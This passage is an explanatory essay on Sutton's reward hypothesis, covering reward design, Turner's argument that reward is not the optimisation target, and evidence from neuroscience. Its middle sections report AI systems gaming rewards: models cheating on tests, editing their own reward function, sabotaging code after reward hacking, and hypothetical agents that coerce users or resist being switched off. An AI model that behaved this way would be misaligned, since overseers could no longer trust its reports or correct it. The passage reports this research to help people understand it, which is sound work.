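| The function that computes the number | The rule "1 per unit of dirt", applied by a sensor in the bin | Yes, at least as a mathematical rule |
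| The event that earns the number | Dirt going into the bin | Only if the goal is about that event |
| A feeling that goes with it | None, as far as anyone knows | No |

Rewards have to be numbers because the hypothesis is about their sums and averages. We can add a collected can to a bump against the wall only after a rule gives each a number. The hypothesis doesn't require any feeling, since the mathematics is the same for a machine that feels nothing. Whether reward in people is the same as pleasure is a separate question.

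The number and the event usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. If the sensor jams, the robot collects dirt and receives no 1s. If the sensor fires by itself, the robot receives 1s without collecting anything. So "the robot maximises its reward" could mean that it collects as much dirt as it can, or that it gets as many 1s as it can. The difference matters once a robot can reach its own sensor, because it could then trigger the sensor without collecting dirt.

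### What it means to receive a reward

In lecture slides on the history of AI, Sutton describes reward as a way to put "goals in terms of experience". To use reward, a designer who wants a clean floor has to turn that goal about the world into a goal about what the agent experiences, such as the signals from a dirt sensor.

A designer who sees more than the agent can supply the signals, so they need not come from the agent's own sensors. Bowling and colleagues show that their theorem still holds in that case if one replaces the agent's histories with the designer's.

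Suppose the robot has only the sensor in its bin, while the designer has a camera on the ceiling. The robot can itself work out a reward of 1 per unit collected, but the designer has to send a penalty of 1 per step for every unit still on the floor, because the robot doesn't see the whole floor. Such a reward can look erratic to the robot. It may do the same thing on the same square and receive −3 one day and −8 another, because a child has dropped crumbs in the next room.

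The designer's view has limits too. Bowling and colleagues define a designer's goal as a ranking of what the designer observes. If a robot pushes dirt under a rug that nobody lifts, the designer observes the same thing as if the robot had removed the dirt, so the two outcomes count as equally good under this definition. The definition therefore leaves out the goal of a designer who wants the floor to be clean whether or not anyone looks.

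### Whether reward belongs to the environment or the agent

Sutton and Barto count the machinery that computes the reward as part of the environment, even when it is inside a robot's body. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, describes an opposing view found in work by Satinder Singh and colleagues from 2009. On this view, the environment only moves from one state to the next, and the agent evaluates what happens and produces the reward itself. An outer process such as evolution builds the function the agent uses to do this, and the agent can't change it during its lifetime.

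If the reward is in the environment, researchers can compare agents fairly against one definition. By contrast, two cleaning robots that computed their own rewards might report totals of 10 and 500 for the same clean floor. If the reward is in the agent, people can design environments without designing rewards for them, and Mathewson suggests that the signal may be easier for the agent to interpret.

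Where we place the machinery that computes reward doesn't change which policy is best, because the rewards and their totals stay the same. It does affect whose goal we take the reward to express. For example, an outer process that selects reward functions by how many descendants they lead to might select one that rewards eating sugar. The animal then gets no reward for having descendants, even though its reward function was selected because it led to more of them.

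Mathewson's own answer is that rewards come from people in every reinforcement learning environment Mathewson knows of. For example, somebody decided that a balanced pole is good and wrote code to reward it. Even the reward for winning at Go required a decision, because Go's rule sets differ in rare cases on who has won, and the programmers had to adopt one that a computer can score.

### A robot that makes its own dirt

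The cleaning robot's designer wants a clean floor but rewards the robot for each unit of dirt it collects. Suppose there are 10 units on the floor. If the robot collects them and stops, it gets a reward of 10. If it then dumps the dirt back on the floor and collects it again, and does this five times, its total reward is 60. With more time it could get more, so the best policy under this reward is to keep dumping and collecting the same dirt indefinitely.

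| What the robot does | +1 per unit collected | +1 per unit collected, −1 per unit tipped out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cleans up and stops | 10 | 10 |
| Cleans up, then tips out and re-collects five times | 60 | 10 |
| The same, then tips everything out once more | 60 | 0 |

With the reward in the last column, the robot no longer gains by tipping, but without discounting it is indifferent between stopping and going round again. A discount factor of 0.9 makes stopping better. The robot loses 10 in reward immediately when it tips out 10 units, and collecting them again adds at most 9 after discounting, because that takes at least one step.

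The original reward does not achieve the designer's goal, but this is no counterexample to Sutton's claim that a suitable reward exists, because one does exist and the designer chose a different one. The original reward expresses the goal of collecting as much dirt as possible, and the robot pursues that goal very successfully.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that people's beliefs about how to reach their goals distort the rewards they write, so that the rewards mix ends with means. The robot's reward has this flaw, because collecting dirt is a means to a clean floor, and a good one only while nobody is adding dirt. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) examines when optimising a substitute for the true goal can make behaviour worse. It uses "optimising" for any search that tends towards higher reward, whether or not it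 ever reaches the best policy. This matters here because the reward and the cleanliness of the floor rise together at first, as the robot improves from collecting nothing to collecting all 10 units. A designer who stopped watching then would think the reward was fine.

Designers do catch such mistakes. Mathewson describes how Sony's researchers trained a program for the racing game Gran Turismo and rewarded it for progress around the track. The program learned to follow an opponent that was fast enough, which earned plenty of reward without the risk of a collision. The researchers wanted it to win, so they added a reward for overtaking.

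The difficulty matters more if we take the hypothesis as a working assumption, because a way of thinking about goals is less useful if people who adopt it keep writing down the wrong goal. Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if a person has to define the reward before an agent can start on anything new.

### Whether training gives an agent reward as its goal

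The robot that tips out its bin gets both more dirt and more 1s, so we can't tell from its behaviour which it is aiming for, if either. Researchers disagree about whether agents trained by reward will aim at reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that they mostly won't.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. One could test the cleaning robot by letting it either press a switch that makes the sensor fire with no dirt in the bin or clean a dirty room with the sensor unplugged; a reward optimizer would press the switch.

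In 2023 Turner limited the argument to a family of methods called model-free policy gradients. A simple member of the family, REINFORCE, makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose the robot can pick up a sock or leave it, and one adjustable number, θ, sets the probability p that it picks the sock up:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

When θ is 0, the probability is 50 per cent. Each time the robot picks up the sock and gets a return of G, the algorithm adjusts θ:

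new θ = θ + αG(1 − p)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. If α and G are both 1, the first reward moves θ from 0 to 0.5, which raises the probability to 62 per cent, and a second reward raises it to 71 per cent. The robot's formula for choosing actions doesn't include the return, which is used only to update θ. The designer can therefore switch off the reward after training, and the robot will keep picking up socks. A large network might still learn to predict reward and act on the prediction, but the procedure doesn't require it to.

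Turner therefore suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", since it strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand that it could press the button itself. By then it already aims to put rubbish away, and it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, so it has a reason not to press it.

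Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that aim to do so. Selection for reward also selects for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

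Certain learning algorithms have also been proved to find the policy with the highest return, but Turner points out that the proofs assume conditions that do not hold outside small problems. An agent that met these conditions would travel across the world to take a highly rewarding drug, because learning would pass the drug's value back, step by step, to wherever the agent was. A real agent that had to try every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner accepts one clear exception, AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by construction but could not be run on any computer.

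Some of the disagreement about the essay is over whether the goal belongs to the training process or the trained agent. Turner had objected to a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, seemed to treat trained systems as reward maximisers. One commenter proposed that both could be right, because training optimises for reward while the trained agent may aim at something else. Turner thought that Bengio had meant the trained agents. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) adds that acting and being trained are separate processes only once training stops. An agent that learns throughout its life chooses actions while feedback reshapes it, so the distinction Turner relies on is less clear.

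Another reader, Olli Järviniemi, endorsed Turner's claim that reward is not by definition an agent's target, then withdrew the endorsement and later restored it with a clarification. Järviniemi considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely, and cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on the tests meant to check its code. On this view, Turner's point is that reward-seeking needs an explanation, and there may well be one.

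This argument doesn't settle whether Sutton's sentence is true. If the robot ends up aiming to put rubbish away, the question is whether some reward represents that aim, even if it isn't the reward that trained the robot. The argument does count against Littman's 2015 version, according to which intelligent behaviour arises from *seeking* reward.

Turner's other main claim, which is closer to Sutton's subject, is that reward doesn't express how good outcomes are and is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement. This can be reconciled with the Markov Reward Theorem, which it seems to contradict directly, because the reward that best expresses a goal may not be the one that best trains an agent to pursue it. Mathewson's account of OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota, illustrates this. A reward for winning and a penalty for losing express the aim of the game. When the researchers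 tried this, the program learned about ten times more slowly and partly stopped improving midway. They got better results from a weighted sum of many signals in the game, with weights chosen by Dota experts, even though maximizing that sum isn't the aim of the game.

### Evidence from trained models

By 2025, language models trained by reinforcement learning were often cheating on their tasks, and many people took this as a refutation of Turner. In a follow-up essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner replied that the term "reward hacking" covers two things. In specification gaming, an AI finds an unintended way to do what earns reward, such as writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. In reward optimization, an AI tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, for instance by rewriting its reward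 function to return the largest possible value. According to Turner, almost all the cases researchers have observed are specification gaming. The robot that tips out its bin is a similar case.

Turner's best evidence is an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers tried to lead a Claude model by stages into modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against one kind of reward-seeking in one model. It is weaker evidence against another kind, in which a model leaves the reward function alone but chooses each action because it expects the action to score well. Turner concedes that there is no reliable test for this, since different motives can produce the same behaviour. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may only be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

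The division between the two kinds of hacking is also less sharp than it looks. A commenter on Turner's follow-up brought up an AI that had instructions to make a function run as fast as possible and overwrote the timer so that it returned 0. Another suggested asking where the AI intervenes on the chain of causes that leads to the reward. The cleaning robot could interfere at several points:

- on the floor, by tipping out dirt;
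- at the sensor, by waving something dark in front of it;
- in the reward function, by changing the 1 to 1,000,000;
- in memory, by overwriting the total.

Overwriting a timer is like fooling the sensor, because the timer is an input to the reward function, not part of it. Most known cases of reward hacking occur early in the chain, though people tend to discuss them as if they occurred later.

One critic of the follow-up thinks that models such as OpenAI's o3 do optimise for reward "in some very weak sense". According to this critic, they seem to try hard to solve the task, even in strange ways that were never rewarded in training, and what they treat as the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. The critic doubts that o3 would take control of its reward signal if it could, but thinks that if the trend continued, the dangers would resemble those of a pure reward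 optimiser.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, distinguishes several aims that people tend to group together as "reward-seeking". A model might care about its reward for the whole episode, or about the return that training credits to its current action. Or it might want its developers to select it for use, and would then give up reward whenever that improved its chances of being selected. A model that writes in the answers to faulty tests out of habit has none of these aims. All of these models could score equally well in training, and they would behave differently only when their aims required different actions.

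Training can also produce aims that nobody rewarded. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) reports that models which learn to exploit flaws in their training tasks go on to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code and pretending to share their trainers' aims. The theory that a trained model simply wants whatever the reward measured doesn't predict this.

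Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022. Turner had assumed that an agent would form other aims before it had any idea of reward, but a language model has read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner still predicts that ordinary training alone will not turn a model into a reward optimizer. Turner would count this prediction as wrong if researchers published a case in which a model trained this way tries to influence the reward signal itself and, across a range of tasks, chooses reward without the task more than 70 per cent of the time.

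### Taking reward from measurements of the world

People often write rewards that miss their goals, and one response is to build rewards from quantities that already exist in the world. David Silver and Sutton proposed this in a 2025 book chapter, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning the kind of agent they have in mind, quotes their plan in full and criticizes it in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

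Silver and Sutton list more than twenty such quantities, including profit, exam results, hunger and energy consumption. They recognise that people couldn't direct an AI towards whatever they wanted if it maximised only one of these. So they suggest using a neural network as the reward function, which would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and output a single number. That number might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken if the user wants to get fitter, or be an exam result if the user wants to learn Spanish.

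The user's feedback then adjusts the function. Suppose the reward for a day starts as 1 per thousand steps plus 1 per hour of sleep. A day with 12,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep scores 18, and a day with 8,000 steps and 8 hours scores 16. The user complains of being tired, and the system raises the weight on sleep from 1 to 3. The days now score 30 and 32, so the agent starts to favour the day with more sleep. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with the user's feedback as the goal at the top and the measurements below it. In this way, a little feedback can guide a lot of learning that needs no human involvement.

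This changes whose goal the reward expresses, because the user decides what the measurements from the world are used for. It also means that the reward changes over time, like Szepesvári's adjustable weight. Silver and Sutton address this in a footnote, saying that one may treat the user's feedback as the single overall reward and the changing function as a means of maximising it. Byrnes doubts that the two descriptions are exactly equivalent.

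Byrnes's main objection is that a measurement differs from what people care about, and a capable enough agent will find ways to improve the measurement without achieving what they care about. If an agent is rewarded for the steps a wearable tracker records, it can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise endlessly and prevent anyone from switching it off. An agent with five years to raise a Spanish exam score could spend that time gathering money to bribe the examiner.

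Silver answers, in a podcast that Byrnes also quotes, that feedback would correct such behaviour. If an AI making paperclips began to cause distress, it would register this and change what it was optimising. Silver adds that this isn't a finished solution and needs an enormous amount of research. But feedback is also a measurement, and Byrnes points out that an agent can raise it by coercing or manipulating the people who give it. Moving feedback to the top level doesn't help if every reward the system could choose leads to dangerous behaviour. Byrnes supports this condition with examples and a challenge to name an exception, but he doesn't prove it. Still, his reply exposes a real weakness in the plan, because the user's satisfaction is an event and feedback is only a number that usually accompanies it.

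The objection appears to assume what Turner denies, that the trained agent will pursue high reward by any available means. Byrnes has a different kind of agent in mind from Turner, one that plans ahead, keeps learning, and judges each plan by a learned estimate of its value. When a strange plan leads to high reward, training raises the estimate and the agent chooses similar plans more often. The estimate can also be wrong about a plan the agent has never tried. The reward normally corrects such errors afterwards, but this is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten the reward function.

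Designers now fix a bad reward by switching the agent off, changing the reward and starting again, as Sony's researchers did. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to keep making money, until agents can plan well enough to treat the designer's intervention as an obstacle. Limiting the reward to the next hour might avoid the problem, but the agent would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

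Byrnes nevertheless thinks there is probably some combination of reward function and training environment that would produce a highly capable agent that cares about people. This is a stronger claim than Sutton's, because it is about what a reward would train an agent to want, not only what a reward can represent. Byrnes asks Silver and Sutton to write down the code for such a reward so that others can look for ways to game it.

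## Whether human and animal purposes fit a single number

Sutton's statement of the hypothesis covers "what we mean by goals and purposes", and most of the goals we talk about belong to people and animals. A designer can adjust a robot's task until a reward fits it, but nobody designs the purposes of a woman who wants to bring up her children well, keep her promises and get some sleep, so a reward would have to fit them as they are.

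### Sutton's case

Sutton admitted in the AIhub interview that the idea of reward can seem reductionist and almost demeaning, because it suggests that our lives are only about pleasure and pain. He compared it to the idea that we are made of atoms, which we have got used to and don't mind, because the way the atoms are arranged is special. Similarly, he said, we may be "really complicated reward maximisers" in a complicated world, and "that reduction does not demean us".

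This answers the worry about dignity, but it is no evidence that the reduction is correct. Sutton's best evidence is that animals obviously learn by reward and penalty. That shows that reward shapes a lot of behaviour, but not that it accounts for every purpose.

Sutton also thinks people generally make up their explanations for what they do. If so, a man who says he visits his aunt out of duty, and not for anything he gets from it, may be wrong about himself. But such explanations are a large part of what we ordinarily mean by a purpose. Anyone who defends the hypothesis by discarding them is making a claim about what drives behaviour, which is closer to Littman's 2015 version than to Sutton's sentence.

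In 2023 Sutton discussed the hypothesis with Julia Haas, a philosopher of mind at DeepMind. According to Taha's report, the discussion distinguished reward from pleasure and pain, biological signals that often accompany reward but can diverge from it. The example was an athlete who endures painful training to achieve a later goal.

A harder case is a woman who leaves money in her will for a scholarship. She wants students to benefit after her death, when she can no longer receive any reward. A defender can say that her reward comes when she signs the will and expects it to work. But then a forged will that she believed in would serve her purpose just as well, and she would surely disagree. An outside observer could still score what happens to the students, so a reward exists, but she doesn't receive it.

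Sutton and Haas also applied the hypothesis to morality. On the view Taha describes, the rewards we associate with moral judgements govern our sense of right and wrong. We pick up our litter partly because other people approve, and different societies reward different things, which would help explain why their moral judgements differ. This explains picking up litter in a crowded park better than picking it up on an empty beach, where nobody can approve. One can add a reward for having a clear conscience, but if the only evidence for that reward is that the person picked up the litter, the explanation is as empty as those Chomsky objected to in Skinner.

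Taha reports that the two agreed that reward plays a fundamental role in moral cognition, but disagreed about exactly how it relates to pleasure and pain, and about recognising AI agents as individuals. The disagreement about pleasure matters more for the hypothesis. The scholarship would be a counterexample if reward were simply pleasure. Defining reward as whatever number fits a person's purposes would avoid the counterexample but make the hypothesis much harder to test.

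### Inconsistent choices

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's choices often depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. In one of their best-known problems, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most respondents would rather save 200 of them for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. But when the choice is between 400 people dying for certain and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die, most take the gamble. The outcomes and their probabilities are the same in both versions, so a reward that depends only on the outcomes cannot favour the certain option in one and the gamble in the other.

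The disease problem partly supports Bowling and colleagues' reply that people can have a consistent goal and still choose badly. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible on average should find the two options equally good, since each saves 200 on average. The wording could then influence their choice without conflicting with that goal.

For people who have a definite preference each time, the reply needs evidence of their goal besides their choices. One could show them both versions side by side. Those who say the wording misled them probably have a consistent goal that one of their answers served badly. But if others understand that the versions are equivalent and still stand by both answers, it is hard to say what their consistent goal would be.

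Even where the reply works, it supports only the claim about goals. Sutton's remark that we may *be* reward maximisers is about how people behave, so inconsistent choices are evidence against it unless the reward depends partly on how a choice is worded.

### Values without a ranking

A reward places every outcome on one scale. Abel and colleagues doubt that all values fit on such a scale. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. They wonder what common measure could apply to both a walk on the beach and breakfast.

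The completeness condition allows ties, so a critic has to show that having no ranking differs from being indifferent. Bowling and colleagues contrast someone who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana with someone who has no preference at all between justice and mercy. If one option improves slightly, someone who was indifferent will now prefer it, but someone who had no ranking may still have none.

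Suppose Ana has two job offers, teaching near her parents and working on a research ship, and she finds neither better. The school then offers another $500 a year. She prefers this to the school's original offer. If she had been indifferent between the original offer and the ship, she would now have to prefer the school, by transitivity:

- The original school offer is exactly as good as the ship.
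- The improved school offer is better than the original one.
- So the improved school offer is better than the ship.

If Ana still finds neither job better, she was not indifferent. Suppose the ship and the original offer are both worth 50. The improved offer must be worth more, say 51, so the ship would have to be worth both 50 and 51 to tie with each offer.

A defender can say that one job is better and Ana doesn't know which. That is sometimes true, and the test can't rule it out. Another reply is that Ana has to choose anyway and her choice will reveal her ranking, but it won't if she chooses by tossing a coin. A stronger argument is that having no ranking can cost her money. If she turns down the school's improved offer to take the ship, and later gives up the ship for the school on its original terms, she ends up with $500 a year less than the school had offered her. She can avoid this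 by remembering what she turned down, but then her choices depend on her history.

A designer who only wants an assistant to make acceptable choices for Ana can give the ship a value of 60 and the school 50. The assistant will always pick the ship, which she doesn't mind. This meets a loose version of the weaker standard, but not the stronger one, because the reward contains a preference Ana doesn't have. At one point per $500, it implies that the school would have to pay more than $5,000 extra to attract her. Two rewards could represent her view more faithfully, one with these values and the other with them swapped. Ana would then count as preferring an option only when both rewards favour it. Bowling and colleagues note that Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962.

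Chang's example also suggests the defender's best reply, that a purpose supplies the missing respect in which to compare two things. A stick is better than a billiard ball for propping open a window. Ana can also rank the jobs by how well they let her see her parents, or by how much they would teach her about the sea. She gets stuck only when she considers all her purposes together. So incomparable values are little threat to the claim that each purpose has its own reward, but they are a serious objection to the claim that one reward represents everything a person cares about. The phrase "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" could express either claim.

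### Single-minded pursuit

Bochman's notes on Littman's lecture record another challenge, that good people are not characteristically single-minded in pursuing a goal. A defender can reply that a single number can depend on several activities. Suppose a father's reward is the square root of the hours he spends at work plus the square root of the hours he spends with his children. If he has ten hours, his reward is 3.16 when he spends them all at work and 4.47 when he splits them equally, so he has to divide his time to maximise it.

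But if the two rewards are summed, enough extra reward from work would still make it best for him to neglect his children. Many people think a good parent wouldn't even consider some such trades. This is an everyday case of strict priorities, and a defender of the hypothesis can only reply, as with "safety first", that parents who talk this way may not mean it literally.

Littman also raised the possibility in his lecture that we need time to understand which goals we should pursue. Suppose a student of 20 wants to be a famous pianist and at 40 cares mainly about teaching. We could say that her reward included teaching all along and she discovered this through experience, or we could write a reward that changes with her age. Either reward would fit her life, but nobody could have written it when she was 20, and neither would help her decide whether the change was for the better.

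### Hunger, warmth and set points

Some needs don't seem to involve maximising anything. An animal has to keep its body temperature and glucose near ideal levels, or set points, and too much can be as bad as too little. Biologists call this process homeostasis. Sutton told Hanson that homeostasis and reward maximising are "like opposites" in one respect, because homeostasis drives errors to zero while a reward maximiser has to maximise something.

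Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, show how to turn one into the other. They treat the animal's internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each need. The animal's drive, D, is its distance from the set points, and the reward for an outcome is the reduction in drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

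Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of warmth. Using straight-line distance, its drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. It can eat and then warm up, or do these in the other order:

| Order | Drive at the start, after one step, after two | Rewards | Total | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat, then warm up | 5, 4, 0 | 1, 4 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Warm up, then eat | 5, 3, 0 | 2, 3 | 5 | 4.7 |

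The same meal is worth 1 to the cold animal and 3 to the warm one. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an unmet need lowers the reward from meeting another. They relate this to experiments in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces appetite for phosphorus. Their general formula allows powers other than 2. With suitable powers, a given amount of food is worth more to a hungrier animal, and the animal prefers a reliable supply to a risky one with the same average.

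Without discounting, the order makes no difference, because the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk between two fixed points, where the total descent minus the total ascent is the same whichever path one takes. An animal could therefore come close to freezing, warm up at the last moment and lose nothing. Discounting removes this problem. If the drive is D₀ at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on after each step, the return over an endless run is

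G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it maximizes its return by minimizing the discounted sum of its later drives. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are equivalent aims, provided the animal discounts the future.

Driving an error to zero is a form of maximising, since minus the size of the error is highest when the error is zero. This answers Sutton's contrast between the two. His other contrast, between being told what to do and figuring it out, concerns how a system finds its behaviour, and living things do both. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals'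 temperature rose above normal because they had learned to correct for the drop before it occurred.

The number an animal learns from can still differ from the number that measures its needs. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to work a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and other sensations to estimate how much a drink will reduce thirst. If so, the animals were learning from this estimate, which can be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin, which has no calories, in the same way.

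### Needs that might still resist

Hamidi and Deacon, in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that having several needs does not refute the hypothesis, because Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines them into one number. They object that bodily quantities have lethal limits, so an animal has to satisfy its needs rather than maximise anything. Their example is the goal of gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget.

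Suppose an animal that forages for a day gains 10 units of food but has a 2 per cent chance of being eaten, while one that hides gains nothing and is safe. If the animal may run an average risk of at most 1 per cent a day, its best policy is to forage at random on half of all days. As in Szepesvári's constrained problems, no fixed penalty for risk makes this mixture the only best policy. Hamidi and Deacon trace the difficulty to the independence condition.

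The mathematics is right, but it is less clear that any animal has this goal. A lethal limit applies to what happens to the animal, so a reward can express it by penalising the animal for crossing it or by counting the rewards the animal loses by dying. The difficulty comes from limiting an *average* risk. An animal that forages on half of all days may go out when it is hungry and hide when it is full, which a reward that depends on hunger can easily express. To find evidence of a risk budget, one would have to keep hunger and danger constant and see whether the animal still mixed foraging and hiding in a fixed proportion.

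Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution violates completeness. Grass and grasshoppers survive in different ways, and nothing makes one better than the other. But this compares organisms, while completeness is about how one goal ranks outcomes. Sutton's hypothesis allows grasshoppers their own reward, so the argument works only if evolution itself has a goal, and Hamidi and Deacon describe evolution as having no purpose. They are more persuasive when they ask where rewards come from. Keramati and Gutkin derive reward from set points, but the set points still need an explanation, and evolution is the usual one.

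### Dopamine and the single number

Neuroscientists have looked for something like reward in the brain itself. The best-known candidate involves dopamine, a chemical that some neurons in the midbrain release. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount how Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from monkeys with a quantity from reinforcement learning, the reward prediction error:

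δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

Here r is the reward that arrives, v(s) is the value the animal expected, and v(s′) is the value of its new situation. Suppose juice is worth 5 and no reward follows it. If the juice is completely unexpected, the error is 5. If the monkey fully expected it, the error is 5 − 5 = 0, and if the expected juice doesn't come, the error is −5. In the 1997 paper, 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded dopamine neurons behaved much like this. They fired more for a surprising reward or a cue that predicted one, didn't change their firing for an expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive.

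Later experiments gave evidence that the signal also causes learning. When an animal already knows that one cue predicts food, it normally learns nothing about a second cue added to the first, because the food is no surprise. But rats learned about the added cue when experimenters stimulated their dopamine neurons. These results encouraged the view that the brain broadcasts a single number and learns from it.

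Recent recordings show dopamine responding to more than the amount of reward. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed either the number of drops or the flavour of a reward that rats expected, and dopamine neurons responded to both changes. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release in two brain regions and found that it also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value to the rats. The signal also differs between regions. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) found that dopamine release in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, mainly reflected reward prediction error, while release in the prefrontal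 cortex and amygdala mainly reflected the intensity of the stimulus.

Neurons can also differ in what they predict about the same reward. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025) describes research by its scientists in which dopamine neurons together encoded a map of how large future rewards might be and when they might come. The supplement to *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025) lists 43 identified neurons from six mice. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving toward a new paradigm, in which researchers will either greatly improve the prediction-error theory or abandon it.

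The brain's dopamine signal can have many parts for reasons unrelated to how many goals we have. Hamidi and Deacon cite the varied responses of dopamine neurons as a challenge to the idea of a single number, but that variety alone doesn't show that our goals have many parts.

Neurons can signal different errors about a single reward, partly because a prediction can have many parts. Suppose an animal predicts reward partly from where it is and partly from what it has seen. If the part based on place rises by 2 and the part based on sight falls by 1, two neurons could signal +2 and −1, although the overall error is +1. Neurons can also predict different amounts of the same juice. If 5 drops arrive, a neuron that predicted 2 fires more and one that predicted 8 fires less, but both respond to juice on a single scale. Errors about neutral cues may help an animal learn how the world works, which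 is useful whatever its goals are.

The most relevant case is a brain that keeps track of different rewards separately. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that animals learn one value for food, another for drink and so on, and weight each by the current need:

v = (hunger × food value) + (thirst × drink value)

Suppose one path leads to food worth 6 and another to water worth 4. If hunger is 1 and thirst is 2, multiplying each value by the matching need makes the paths worth 6 and 8, so the animal goes to the water. After it drinks, thirst falls to 0.5, the paths are worth 6 and 2, and it goes to the food. Keeping separate values for food and water lets the animal change its preference immediately. Millidge and colleagues use the same idea to explain an experiment in which rats had learned to associate one lever with sugar juice and another with very unpleasant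 salt water. When the experimenters put the rats in a state like salt deprivation, which they had never experienced, the rats went straight to the salt lever.

At each moment, though, the model chooses by one number, the weighted sum. Millidge and colleagues prove that if the needs stay constant, the model computes the same values as ordinary learning from a single reward. If the needs vary, hunger and thirst can be treated as part of the state, and the reward can depend on them. Storing the parts separately is a better way to learn, for much the same reason Vamplew and colleagues gave for artificial agents, but that doesn't mean the total is the wrong description of the goal.

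Millidge and colleagues tested their idea on recordings of 19 neurons from one monkey, which had seen five pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. Some neurons responded more to the pictures that predicted banana, and others to those that predicted juice. Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary because it used so little data. The original experimenters had also let the monkey choose between the rewards, and used its choices to place all five on one scale of value. So, at least for juice and banana, a single number could describe how much the monkey wanted each reward, even though some of its neurons responded differently to the two.

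Choices would be better evidence that goals have many parts, for example if an animal had no consistent rate of exchange between food and safety even when its needs and surroundings stayed the same. A uniform dopamine signal wouldn't prove that goals fit a single number, because Ana's neurons could all encode the same prediction error even if she had no ranking of the school and the ship.
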